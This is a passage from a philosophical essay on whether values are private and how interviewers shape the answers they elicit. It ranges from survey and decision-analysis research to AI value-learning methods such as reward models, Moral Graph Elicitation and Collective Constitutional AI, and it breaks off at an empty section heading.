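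The example assumes that people have private opinions, so it can't show that they do. In a 2020 paper, Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott tested the idea in Saudi Arabia, where custom gave husbands a large say in whether their wives worked. They brought 500 married men aged 18 to 35 to sessions in Riyadh, each with about 30 men, mostly from the same neighbourhood. Each man said privately whether he agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, then guessed how many of the others in the room agreed. About 87% agreed, but the men guessed about 63% on average.

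The researchers then told a randomly chosen half of the men the true figure. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men told the figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of the others. Three to five months later, about 16% of the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% in the other group. The share who had found such a job did not clearly differ between the groups.

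Some men may have told the researchers what they thought educated foreigners wanted to hear, but about 80% still agreed in a separate survey that concealed each man's own answer. The statement is also mild, and most of the men who agreed with it took the gift card. Accepting that women may work is an attitude and needn't express any deep commitment to women's freedom.

Even so, the result is hard to explain if values belong to groups. Someone who asked what these neighbourhoods valued would have to choose between what most of the men privately believed and what they thought the others believed. The supposed norm survived because individual men who disagreed with it kept quiet. What the men did depended heavily on the group, but most of them had a view of their own before they heard the true figure. The experiment mainly measured what they did next, so it leaves open whether learning the figure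 also strengthened that view.

### When people want only what they can get

Kuran thought that preference falsification could eventually change what people privately want. If nobody speaks against a custom, children grow up without hearing the case against it, and in time the objections that people were afraid to voice no longer occur to them. A confidential survey would then find no hidden disagreement.

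The philosopher Jon Elster described a related process in *Sour Grapes* (1983). The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls such a preference adaptive, meaning it has shifted, without the person noticing, to fit what she can get. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. One test is to lower the branch and see whether the fox still refuses the grapes. But a person who has gone without something for thirty years may have permanently lost the taste for it, so the test can miss the most important cases.

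Amartya Sen, the economist and philosopher, argued that people in lasting hardship often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their contentment is a poor measure of how well they live. He cites a survey of health in Bengal from 1944, the year after a famine. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, though they were probably no healthier. The answers were about health, not values, but they show how far low expectations can distort a sincere report.

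Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to values in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years with a violent husband. Vasanti disliked the abuse but saw it as something women had to put up with, and apparently did not think she had a right to be free of it. She later left him, became involved with a women's organisation that lent her money, and came to see her situation differently.

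This case is awkward for defenders of the privacy claim because Vasanti's earlier outlook was sincere, lasting and her own. A confidential interviewer would have recorded it correctly. If it was still a bad guide to what she cared about, then a value can belong to someone without deserving much weight. The case is just as awkward for people who think that communities determine values. Her community's norms had taught her to expect so little, and if those norms also determined what she valued, nobody could say that they had misled her. The women's organisation had norms too, so it isn't enough to say that she exchanged one group for another. Her new outlook has a better claim than the old one if she would keep it after hearing the case for each.

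The label "adaptive" is also risky, because outsiders can attach it to any choice they dislike. Uma Narayan replied to arguments of this kind in 2002 by discussing women in a Sufi community in Old Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. Many of them resented parts of this, but they also valued the standing it gave them and knew what they would lose by giving it up. They were bargaining with the options they had, and had not simply adjusted their desires to match those options. An outsider can't tell just from seeing a woman comply with a custom whether she is hiding her view, making the best of a bad choice, or no longer able to imagine anything else. Often only she can say which, and even she may not be able to if her preferences have adapted.

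### How private is Maria's honesty?

Ownership is the most defensible of the three senses of "private". A value can belong to one person even if she learned it from her parents and it concerns the whole country. The Saudi men held a view that they wrongly thought their neighbours rejected, and the chaplain holds one that his committee overruled. Groups can have values too, but we can't infer the members' values from the group's.

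Another part of the privacy claim is that a person's values don't depend on other people, which is true of only some values. Maria's wish to honour her parents as her parish understands it depends on the parish, but her wish to spare her mother a wait at the door doesn't. An interviewer could tell which kind a value is by asking Maria whether she would still care about it if everyone around her stopped caring.

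Values are only sometimes private in the sense that the person who holds them knows them best. Each Saudi man knew his own view better than his neighbours did, because he had kept it from them. But the widows of Bengal reported their health less accurately than a doctor would have, and a friend of Vasanti's might have noticed what she no longer let herself want.

Values aren't private in the strongest sense, that nobody else can know them. We already have reason, from the private language argument, to doubt that "honesty" could name something only Maria can know. The men in Riyadh are a more ordinary reason, because their view was a secret and the researchers still learned it by asking each man where his neighbours couldn't hear.

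## What does the interviewer add to the answer?

Even when no one else can hear, a person asked about their values has an audience in the interviewer. The interviewer also chooses the words, the order of the questions and when to stop. Under the neutrality claim, the interviewer can do all this and still record the value unchanged. Survey researchers have tried for decades to make interviews work that way, mainly by limiting what interviewers may say.

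### The same words for everyone

In a standardised interview, the interviewer reads every question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a word means, the interviewer can repeat the question or the answer options, or ask what the word means to her, but he can't explain it. Supporters of this method treat the interviewer as a source of error, and argue that he can't mislead anyone if he never interprets a question.

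In *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, the anthropologists Suchman and Jordan (1990) objected that standardised interviews rely on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it. In *Survey Interviews as Talk-in-Interaction*, Schegloff (2002) discusses two of their transcripts. In one, an interviewer asks Mrs. E whether her family's income was more or less than $20,000, and she says it was more. He then has to read the rest of the question, a long list of kinds of income to include. "More," she says again. "It was more income." In ordinary conversation, people repeat a question when they haven't understood the answer, so she spells hers out.

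In the other, more troubling transcript, a doctor tells an interviewer that he is "pretty similar to most doctors", then describes how most doctors rely on drugs and surgery, and finally places himself in a small group with a more natural approach. An interviewer who ticked a box after the first sentence would have recorded the opposite of his final answer. Suchman and Jordan used the case to argue that interviewers should let people elaborate. But Schegloff guesses that the interviewer paused after the first sentence, and a pause often means that the listener disagrees. The doctor may have found a better answer by talking, or he may have changed a good one because the interviewer said nothing.

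### How many half bathrooms?

*How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data* describes an experiment that Conrad and Schober published in a journal in 1997. They tested whether explaining questions makes answers more or less accurate. Twenty-two professional interviewers telephoned people in a laboratory and asked 12 questions from government surveys. The respondents answered from floor plans, receipts and descriptions of invented people, so the researchers knew the right answers. Half the interviewers had to stick to the script, while the others could explain a question whenever they thought a respondent might have misunderstood it.

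One question was how many half bathrooms a house had. Some people's floor plans showed a small room with a toilet and a sink, which clearly counts as one. Other people's plans showed a room with only one fixture, which doesn't count because the official definition requires two.

| | Script only | Free to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers, clear cases | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, unclear cases | 28% | 87% |
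| Median length of interview | 3.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Interviewers who could explain gave explicit guidance on about two thirds of the answers. They got something wrong in about 7% of those cases, and the respondent also answered wrongly in fewer than half of that 7%. These interviewers influenced the answers far more than the others did and made them much better, so an interviewer's influence is not in itself an error.

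The experiment worked because "half bathroom" already had an official definition. Suppose an interviewer asks Maria, "Should you tell your mother the truth?" If she asks whether he means every time or only the first time, he can safely explain. But if she asks whether it is really lying when her mother will have forgotten by teatime, he has no official definition to give, and by answering he would make part of the value judgment for her.

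Explaining a question can still help with opinions, because people may disagree about what it refers to. Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun (2020), in *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions*, had interviewers ask 490 Americans five factual and five opinion questions twice. The first interview was standardised. In the second, half the respondents had an interviewer who could explain terms such as "good times" in a question about the economy. Explanations led more people to change their answers, which the researchers took as a sign that the explanations had corrected misunderstandings. The benefit was no greater for opinions than for facts. But an earlier report on the same study, Hubbard, Antoun and Conrad (2012), in *Conversational interviewing and the comprehension of opinion questions*, attributes the effect largely to one opinion question and one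 factual question.

A changed answer to a question about values is also ambiguous, because the interviewer may have either clarified the question or steered the respondent. Conrad and Schober could rule out steering in a study of housing and shopping published in 2000. As Hubbard and colleagues recount, 22% of answers changed when the second interviewer could explain the questions and 11% when he couldn't. The researchers then asked people which purchases they had in mind. With explanations, 95% of the "yes" answers referred to purchases that fitted the official definition, compared with 57% without them. Maria's answer about her honesty can't be checked this way.

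### Miners and travellers

In his 1996 book *InterViews*, the psychologist Steinar Kvale compared interviewers to miners and travellers. A miner digs for nuggets that are already in the ground and tries not to contaminate them with leading questions. This is something like the retrieval view. A traveller walks through a country talking to people, and the story he brings home depends partly on his route. He can accept that the country was there before he came, but he knows that another traveller would describe it differently.

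James Holstein and Jaber Gubrium went further in *The Active Interview* (1995). They criticised researchers for treating respondents as vessels of answers, and argued that respondent and interviewer always produce meaning together. They therefore wanted interviewers to suggest ways of looking at a subject and record how the respondent moves between them. In one of their examples, a woman caring for her mother, who has dementia, says she has mixed feelings about it and asks the interviewer how she is supposed to answer. She feels guilty as a daughter for sometimes wishing her mother gone, but as a wife and mother she feels that her mother is intruding on the family.

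A standardised interviewer could only tell the daughter to answer however seemed right to her. The active interviewer keeps both answers and notes which role each belongs to, which is clearly more informative. But she may have felt her guilt every evening for years, so it doesn't follow that she and the interviewer created it. If interviewers and respondents always make meaning together, we also need a way to tell an interviewer who draws out a daughter's guilt from one who talks her into it. Neither the traveller nor the active interviewer has an obvious test for this.

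### The interviewer's opportunities

In *Knowing What You Want*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein listed ways in which an elicitor can shape an answer. They put them into four groups, which we can apply to Maria's interview:

- The interviewer defines the issue. He decides that there is a problem, which replies count as options, what to call them and how Maria should express her answer. "Lying to your mother" and "going along with her" can describe the same reply.
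- He influences her perspective through what he draws to her attention, how important he makes it seem and when he asks. Maria might favour the truth on a calm afternoon and a story on the morning after a bad night.
- He changes her confidence in her answer. If he sums up twenty minutes of hesitation in one neat sentence, she may believe that her view was always that clear.
- He changes Maria herself, by undermining a way of seeing the matter, giving her a new one or deepening one she already had.

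According to the chapter, a confusing interviewer produces random errors, while one who hints at the correct response produces systematic ones. An interviewer who makes people's views seem clearer than they are can produce answers that are too extreme. More interviews would reduce only the random errors, because averaging answers influenced by the same hint doesn't remove the hint's effect.

An interviewer can't avoid all this by saying less, because he still has to call each reply something and ask at some time of day. Even the unit of measurement can determine much of the answer, as Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff showed in 1979. They asked people to judge how serious a loss to society a death from each of 34 causes was, compared with a standard loss of $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. On average, the first group judged a death caused by alcohol to be 0.91 times as serious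 as the standard, and the second group 0.89 times. Taken literally, these answers put the loss at $910,000 and $8,900. The two groups agreed closely on which deaths were worse (their average judgements had a correlation of 0.94). So the respondents supplied the ordering, but the researchers' choice of standard largely determined the dollar amounts.

### Building an answer openly

Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, used this result to argue for a different kind of survey. They believe that people have strong values about nature but don't store them as sums of money. A researcher who wants a sum should therefore, in their view, work like an architect building something defensible rather than an archaeologist uncovering what is already there. They argue that the survey helps construct the price, but they don't dispute that the value already exists.

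There is no true price to compare the result against, so the procedure is judged by five criteria. It should allow for the many different things people care about, give people little reason to refuse to answer, and leave out considerations that don't bear on the decision. It should also separate facts from values and ask the right question. For example, a company that pollutes a lake has to pay for the damage, so asking residents what they would pay is the wrong question.

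Their method has four steps. They designed it for groups of citizens, but it can be adapted for Maria.

The first step is to list everything that matters. Maria mentions only her mother's distress and her own honesty, and has probably left something out. In 2008 Samuel Bond, Kurt Carlson and Ralph Keeney reported studies in which people listed their objectives for a personal decision, such as choosing an internship, then marked every objective that mattered to them on a longer list. People had omitted nearly half of the objectives they later marked, and they considered the omitted ones about as important as those they had thought of themselves. An interviewer who never prompts Maria may therefore get only half her reasons. But some people may mark anything that sounds respectable, so the interviewer could add a few worthy but irrelevant objectives to the list and see whether Maria marks those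 too.

Stories and pictures can also bring out things she hasn't mentioned, although they aren't neutral either. Satterfield asked 32 people to write a story about a person photographed in an ancient forest, and gave 35 others a photograph of a logged clearing instead. In the forest group, 25 people expressed a spiritual or philosophical value, compared with 7 in the clearing group. Only one person in the forest group mentioned ecological sustainability, compared with 13 in the clearing group. Theَ prompt therefore affects which values come up, but the study can't show that stories bring out more than direct questions, because it had no comparison group who answered them. The interviewer who asked Maria for a moment she was proud of should also have asked for one she regretted, since she might then have described leaving her mother at the door.

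The second step is to score each option and weight each objective. The worst outcome on an objective scores 0 and the best scores 100. To set the weights, Maria compares the changes from worst to best on each objective. She might say that the change from the most to the least distressing reply matters twice as much to her as the change from the most to the least deceptive. This is more definite than rating honesty nine out of ten, because she has to say what she would give up for honesty. Only Maria can say how much the distress matters to her, though her mother's nurse can help predict how distressing each reply would be.

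| | Weight | "He died" | "He's at the shops" | "Tell me about him" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sparing her distress now | 0.6 | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| Not deceiving her | 0.3 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Not leaving her waiting | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Total | | 40 | 60 | 72 |

The interviewer also checks that the weights are consistent. If Maria says that sparing distress matters twice as much as not deceiving her mother, and that not deceiving her matters three times as much as not leaving her waiting, then sparing distress should matter six times as much as not leaving her waiting. If Maria disagrees, she has to reconsider one of her comparisons.

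The third step is to multiply each score by its weight and add up the results. Adding makes sense only if the importance of one objective doesn't depend on how well an option does on the others. If honesty mattered to Maria only when her mother was calm enough to take in the answer, one fixed weight would misrepresent her values. Gregory and colleagues say that this dependence may mean something is missing from the list. Maria's list might be missing a wish to treat her mother as someone who can still understand. Maria doesn't need a price, but in an environmental survey the researchers would also convert the total into dollars, using an item whose price they knew, such as a ton of lost fish.

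The last step is to vary the weights. If the other two weights keep their ratio of three to one, "Tell me about him" wins whenever the weight for sparing distress is between about 0.26 and 0.71. Maria could therefore be quite unsure of her weights and still have a clear answer. But she might have learned that reply from the man at her carers' group. If the interviewer had suggested it instead, the interviewer would have contributed more to the result than any of her weights did.

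Keeney, Detlof von Winterfeldt and Thomas Eppel tried a similar approach with members of the West German public in the 1980s. At two "public value forums" on long-term energy policy, participants worked through which aims a policy should serve and how to weigh them, and the analysts used the results to evaluate the policies. The forums showed that citizens without training in decision analysis can do this kind of work. But the analysts also organised the discussion, so it is harder to know how much of the result came from the participants.

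The version for groups includes a step that looks a lot like steering. When groups arrive at different totals, the analyst can ask each group whether it would accept small changes that bring its total closer to the others'. Those changes may not matter to the group. But an analyst who wants agreement has a motive to keep asking, and people may accept just to end the session.

Some people won't put weights on their values at all. Gregory (2002) explains in *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* that people may refuse to trade something they regard as sacred, or may give a meaningless answer. If Maria thinks that one lie to her mother is as bad as a hundred, she is following an absolute rule, and a weight of 0.3 would imply that a large enough benefit could justify a lie. Gregory advises getting people's permission before asking them to make such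 trade-offs. If Maria refuses, the interviewer should record her refusal as her answer.

### A building code

In 1999 the decision researchers John Payne, James Bettman and David Schkade proposed a "building code" for preferences that people construct when asked. Under it, the interviewer should help a person consider her objectives, several options and more than one perspective, make the trade-offs explicit, and measure her preference in more than one way. The result should depend on relevant facts, such as the number of birds that die, and not on irrelevant ones, such as the order of the questions. The survey about birds in oil ponds fails this standard badly, because the number of deaths hardly affected the payments.

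The code works well when everyone agrees about what ought to matter. Everyone agrees, for example, that Maria's answer shouldn't depend on her social security number. But whether it should depend on her mother's forgetting is part of the question she is trying to answer, so the interviewer can't use the code to settle that. Two careful interviewers could also follow every standard in the code and help Maria build different answers, and we couldn't tell from the standards which answer was hers.

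### When help becomes steering

Suppose Maria is leaning towards telling her mother the truth, and the interviewer asks whether she has thought about her mother's face when she hears it. The question is fair, but to tell whether he is helping Maria, we need to know what he would have said if she had been leaning towards the story about the shops. He is testing her answer if he would have challenged that one too, perhaps by asking about her mother waiting at the door. If he would have nodded and moved on, he is steering her towards the story, even if every question he asks is fair.

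An interviewer can also steer Maria without giving her anything to think about. A frown, a long silence or an arbitrary starting number may change her answer, but she wouldn't accept any of them as a reason for it. The interviewer should therefore influence her answer only by giving her things to consider, and should be as ready to challenge one answer as another.

These conditions rule out a lot but leave some hard cases. The interviewer has to raise one consideration before the other, and the order could decide the outcome. Treating both sides equally also takes judgement. If Maria firmly rejects a cruel reply, he doesn't have to argue for it. If she settled the matter years ago, challenging her equally from both sides may only unsettle her. Even a good interviewer will have some influence on the answer, so the practical problem is finding out how much.

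### Checking the interviewer's share

A second interviewer who doesn't know what Maria told the first one can ask her again. If she gives a different answer, at least one interviewer may have influenced her, although she might also be torn. Survey researchers look for the same thing across many interviews. They estimate ρ, the share of the variation in answers that comes from who did the asking. If each interviewer questions m people, his influence multiplies the variance of the survey's average by

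1 + (m − 1)ρ

If each interviewer conducts 51 interviews, a ρ of only 0.02 doubles the variance, which is as bad as losing half the respondents. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) found in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* that letting interviewers explain questions improved the answers without substantially or frequently increasing interviewer effects. But ρ measures only differences between interviewers. If they all influence answers in the same direction, because they had the same training or because one language model conducts every interview, ρ will be low and the answers can still be wrong.

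Researchers can also check by repeating the question a month later, without the help. If Maria has gone back to her old answer, the interview probably had only a passing effect. People often change their answers anyway, so researchers should compare her with people who also answered twice but had no help the first time. An answer that lasts is good evidence that she holds the view now, but she may have formed it during the first interview. Her hesitations may also be a clue, so the interviewer should note them. Research described by Conrad, in *Conversational Interviewing*, found that answers with "um"s and other hesitations were less reliable than fluent ones.

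The most direct way to test whether interviewers steer answers is to compare interviewers who lean in opposite directions. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 carers between an interviewer who leans towards truth and one who leans towards comfort. If 70% choose truth in the first group and 40% in the second, the interviewer's lean decided the answer for at least 30% of the carers. If nobody reacts against the lean, 40% would choose truth with either interviewer and 30% would choose comfort with either. We can't tell from this calculation which group Maria is in. Satterfield used a similar design, giving people stories for and against logging, and found no systematic difference in how many kinds of value they mentioned. But a story could change which side people took without changing that number.

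With a single person, an interviewer can ask leading questions in opposite directions during one conversation. Kvale defended leading questions as a way to check whether an answer is reliable. The interviewer might say to Maria, "So you'd never lie to her", and later, "So the truth doesn't really matter any more." If she corrects him both times, we have some reason to trust what she says in between.

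Finally, Maria should be able to reject the result later. Just asking her whether the statement is right would be a weak check, given the experiments on choice blindness. It would again be better to have her compare it with an equally attractive rival, without telling her which version came from her interview. If she picks the rival, the interviewer has a good reason to withdraw his version, though he should ask whether she has changed her mind since the interview.

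Maria can make a more useful objection if the interviewer has kept a record of each step. Gregory and colleagues admit that "every value elicitation method affects the values being elicited", and they defend theirs partly on the grounds that other people can inspect how it reached its result. After reading the record, Maria might say that the wait at the door, relative to the other two objectives, matters three times as much as she first said. With the new weights, the truth and the story would both score 50 and "Tell me about him" would score 70, so she could reject the number without giving up the answer.

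## What do AI projects learn when they ask people for their values?

Maria could read the record of her interview, correct one of the weights and keep her conclusion. A company with millions of users can't review such a record with each of them. If it wants its chatbot to act on human values, it needs answers it can collect from many people and turn into numbers for training. Value learning is the general name for methods meant to teach an AI system human values from what people say, choose or do.

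### What 94 papers meant by "values"

Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers on value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human values, to find out what researchers take values to be. 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values. Even so, 90% treated values as measurable, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and 53% treated them as static. Only 29 of the papers gave the number of people who had rated the AI system's replies, and 91% didn't specify whose values the system should follow.

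These habits fit the retrieval view only loosely. Someone who treats a value as measurable assumes that it is fairly definite and that people can report it or show it in their choices. Calling a value "static" means that it doesn't change over time, but a value could change over the years without any survey affecting it. The audit therefore doesn't show how many researchers accept the neutrality claim.

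Some of the figures are more reliable than others. Smart and colleagues report overall agreement between readers of about 85%, but the rates they list for the separate questions average about 70%. Two readers of the same paper usually agreed on whether it treated values as measurable (89%) and whether it relied on preferences (86%). They agreed much less often on whether it treated values as static (51%) and whether it treated them as individual or collective (61%), which is little better than chance. The rubric also counted a paper as treating values as static if it left changes in values unexplained, so a paper could be classified that way without addressing the subject.

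Smart and colleagues started from four famous papers on training AI systems with human judgements, collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and favoured those with the most citations. A sample gathered this way was bound to contain a lot of work on preferences, and it leaves out anything published after 2024.

A paper may also leave values undefined because its claims are modest. The team behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they had fitted it to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and themselves, and not to human values in any broader sense. They didn't confuse preferences with values, but anyone who describes a chatbot trained this way as aligned with human values does.

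### How a comparison becomes a score

Training on preferences usually begins with raters picking the better of two replies to the same message. Engineers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores an AI system's outputs, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher.

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If the two replies have scores r_A and r_B,

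probability that a rater prefers A = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and only the difference between the scores matters. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. For one pair of replies that many people have compared, with a share p preferring A, the best fit is

r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a carer tells a chatbot that her mother keeps asking for her husband, who is dead. Reply A advises the carer to break the news gently, and reply B advises her to ask her mother to talk about him. Engineers ask half the raters "Which advice is better?" and 60% choose A. They ask the other half "Which advice would you want your own family to follow?" and 40% choose A. A reward model fitted only to the first group's answers scores A 0.41 higher than B, and one fitted only to the second group's scores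 A 0.41 lower. If the engineers pool the answers, 50% of raters choose A and the reward model scores the replies equally, although each group favored one of them.

The pooled score would also be zero if half of all raters were firmly for A and half firmly for B, or if everyone had tossed a coin, so it can't distinguish these cases from an effect of wording. The three cases have very different implications for the five claims. Firm disagreement suggests that people have definite views that differ, while coin-tossing suggests that they have no view to report. An effect of wording leaves open whether they had a view before they read the question.

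Unequal numbers cause a further problem. Training usually includes a penalty for moving far from the chatbot's original behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal result of training is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

The table assumes that the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often and that β is 0.05.

| Comparisons that used the first wording | Raters who chose A | Difference in scores | How often the trained chatbot gives A |
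| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 60% | 0.41 | over 99% |
| 70% | 54% | 0.16 | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 30% | 46% | −0.16 | 4% |
| 0% | 40% | −0.41 | under 1% |

A slight majority among the raters can therefore become nearly a fixed rule in the chatbot, and the mix of wordings determines which rule. Real reward models learn from thousands of different messages, so some of these effects may cancel out, but an effect that goes in the same direction across all messages won't. Engineers could give the reward model the wording each rater saw, and it would then learn both patterns. But the comparisons can't show which pattern the chatbot should follow, so somebody would still have to decide.

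### An interview with GPT-4

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describe Moral Graph Elicitation, a method for collecting the reasons behind people's preferences, in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They tried it with 500 Americans chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Their 2024 study used GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. A newer model might ask better questions, but it might also be more persuasive.

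The method has five steps:

1. A participant picks one of three contentious messages and says what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion. In another, a parent has a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third asks which weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. A chatbot based on GPT-4 interviews her. If she offers a slogan, it may ask what good thing the slogan protects. It can also ask about a time when she lived by the value, or about someone she admires for it.
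3. The program sums up her value on a card, which has a title, a one-line instruction and a list of things to pay attention to. She can ask for changes.
4. GPT-4 writes short stories about people who move from the value on one card to the value on another. The participant reads three of them and says whether the person in each story became wiser.
5. Where a majority says yes, the program draws an arrow from the first card to the second. The cards and arrows form the "moral graph", and the program ranks the cards with PageRank, the method that Google developed for web pages.

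The cards use Charles Taylor's idea of a value, and the idea that one value can balance others comes partly from Ruth Chang. A card should list only what matters to the person for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may want a place that is open and quiet enough for a real conversation. Only the quiet would belong on a card, because it reflects something she cherishes about friendship.

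A card like this contains much more information than a rating. The paper gives three cards that people might all call "honesty". One is about admitting the limits of one's evidence, another about avoiding misunderstandings, and the third about saying what feels true even when that is hard. We couldn't tell from Maria's nine out of ten which of these she meant, if any.

PageRank passes support from one value to another. If people judge value A wiser than value B, and value D wiser than A, then D also benefits from the votes that put A above B. In the abortion case, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman found 60 conversations in which a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion. The most common card among these participants, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the ranking as more people voted, but would have slipped slightly if the program had counted only direct votes. They take this as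 a sign that the method finds expertise without anyone having to choose the experts. However, the evidence is one card on one topic, and the effect depends on the assumption that if D is wiser than A and A is wiser than B, then D is wiser than B.

The median participant finished in 15 minutes, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Of the participants, 97% arrived at a card and 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The researchers also ran two comparison studies, each with 300 people, using a method in which participants vote on short statements. Moral Graph Elicitation got better ratings on every relevant question. But someone who has just spent 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer may well feel better represented than someone who has clicked through a list, even if the list recorded people's views more accurately.

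### A card that its owner only half accepted

The paper includes one interview in full. The participant first writes that the girl should not have an abortion, because life is sacred, the baby has a soul and it would be murder. When the chatbot asks for a personal experience, she says that she once thought she was pregnant, and that she would have had an abortion because she was at college and more concerned about herself. Her faith has matured since, and she now looks to the Bible for guidance.

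The resulting card, "Religious Adherence", instructs ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs. She accepts it only if the user is a Christian, since encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate hers. The chatbot replies that the card is specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users, but she says she still isn't satisfied. When the chatbot asks again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answers "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot then thanks her for submitting her value, and the transcript shows no change to the card.

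She reached a card, but the 97% figure doesn't account for reservations like hers. The chatbot's assurance was also misleading. The researchers wanted the study to produce a target for training a model that everyone would use, so she was agreeing to a narrower use of her card than they intended.

The card also omits her starting belief, that abortion kills someone with a soul, because the researchers designed the process to treat claims about how society should be arranged as ideology and to look for the personal concerns behind them. They see this as protection against slogans and political campaigns. It does help distinguish people's own concerns from phrases they have picked up. But her belief about the soul may be what she cares about, and it concerns everyone's pregnancies, not just her own. Mark Sagoff's student, who was judging what her country owed its dead at Gettysburg, might have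 had the same trouble getting her view onto a card.

### Retrieved, constructed or talked into?

The participant in the printed interview had probably cared about following the Bible for years, so in that respect the chatbot retrieved an existing value. Other parts of her card look constructed. It lists feelings of "loyalty and blessing", but she mentions neither in the conversation and instead describes fear and worry. The chatbot may also have persuaded her. It asks whether consulting the Bible makes her feel more confident and more aligned with her values, and she says yes to both. A person can endorse a card whether its contents were retrieved, constructed or suggested to her, so we can't tell from her endorsement which of these happened.

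Across the whole study, people felt about equally well represented whether or not their first message sounded ideological. We would expect this result if the chatbot had found the values behind the slogans, but also if it had written agreeable cards for everybody.

Another result is just as ambiguous. Participants saw a mix of cards from their own scenario and the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply. They picked cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the others 38.3% of the time. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman conclude that the values generalise to new situations. But Forer's personality sketch also seemed to fit nearly every student who read it. A card about abortion that works equally well for homework may be wise, or it may be too vague to guide either conversation.

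The researchers could have separated these explanations by showing each participant her own card and an equally attractive rival, without saying which was which. Instead, before showing someone her new card, the program looked for an earlier card that seemed to mean the same thing and, if it found one, showed her that card in place of her own. Afterwards, 95% of people felt that the merged card represented them well. This is reassuring if the program merged only equivalent cards, but the other approval figures should be discounted if people will accept any card that comes close.

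The paper also doesn't report interviewing people again a month later or comparing chatbots that leaned in opposite directions. Either check would have helped show how much of a card came from the interviewer.

### Who became wiser?

The votes on stories need a separate check, because GPT-4 was instructed to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. It first worked out what the two values were "really about", then explained what the person had understood better after changing. In one example, someone who wants to instil discipline realises that the point was a sense of achievement, and that sparking a child's curiosity serves it better. A good writer could also make the opposite change look wise, with a story about a parent who relied on curiosity, saw that her son never finished anything, and turned to discipline.

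Suppose that 60 out of 100 readers will agree with any well-told story and the other 40 are evenly divided on the merits. Then 80 will say that a parent who moved from discipline to curiosity became wiser, and 80 will say the same of a parent who moved from curiosity to discipline. Researchers could detect this only by showing the two stories to different groups. If both stories won a majority, the votes would reflect the storytelling more than the values. The paper reports no test of this kind, but it acknowledges that GPT-4's biases could influence the stories and that nobody yet knows how far a convincing story can sway people.

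The graph contained only one small cycle, a loop of values in which each was judged wiser than the one before and the first was judged wiser than the last. Having so few cycles could mean that participants shared a consistent sense of which values are wiser, or that GPT-4 tended to write stories in the direction it found plausible and participants simply agreed with it.

The paper also reports a figure of 89%, but describes it in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of participants who thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. In an appendix, it is the share of people with a "less wise" value who endorsed the winning value over their own. These are different because a participant could think their value's position was fair and still believe it should have won.

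### Voting on statements

Collective Constitutional AI, the template for the two comparison studies, collected people's views without an interviewer. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. People submitted short statements on a website called Polis and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge replies during training, and trained a chatbot on it.

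Polis sorts voters into groups whose members tend to vote alike, and favours statements that every group supports. One of its measures multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. A statement with 95% support in one group and 50% in another scores 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475. A statement with 70% support in both scores 0.49, so it ranks higher despite its lower average support. This stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also favours statements that people can interpret differently. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman list some that people supported, including "The AI should always do the right thing" and "The AI should be fun". Maria and her sister could both vote for the first and still disagree about what to tell their mother.

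Other people still shape the result here, even though no chatbot persuades the participants. The organisers wrote the opening statements, removed some of the submitted ones, merged similar ones and reworded them as training instructions, which a model then interpreted. A vote for someone else's statement is also weak evidence that the voter already held that view, since people readily select listed objectives that they would not have come up with on their own.

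In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible replies to sensitive questions and explain their choices. It then checked their judgements against its Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, and revised parts of the document where the two disagreed. A concrete reply is easier to judge than a phrase like "the right thing", and a written reason may show what a rater objected to. Most of the time, though, people were judging replies that a model had written, and the reply they wanted may not have been among the four they saw.

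### Values from a month of small talk

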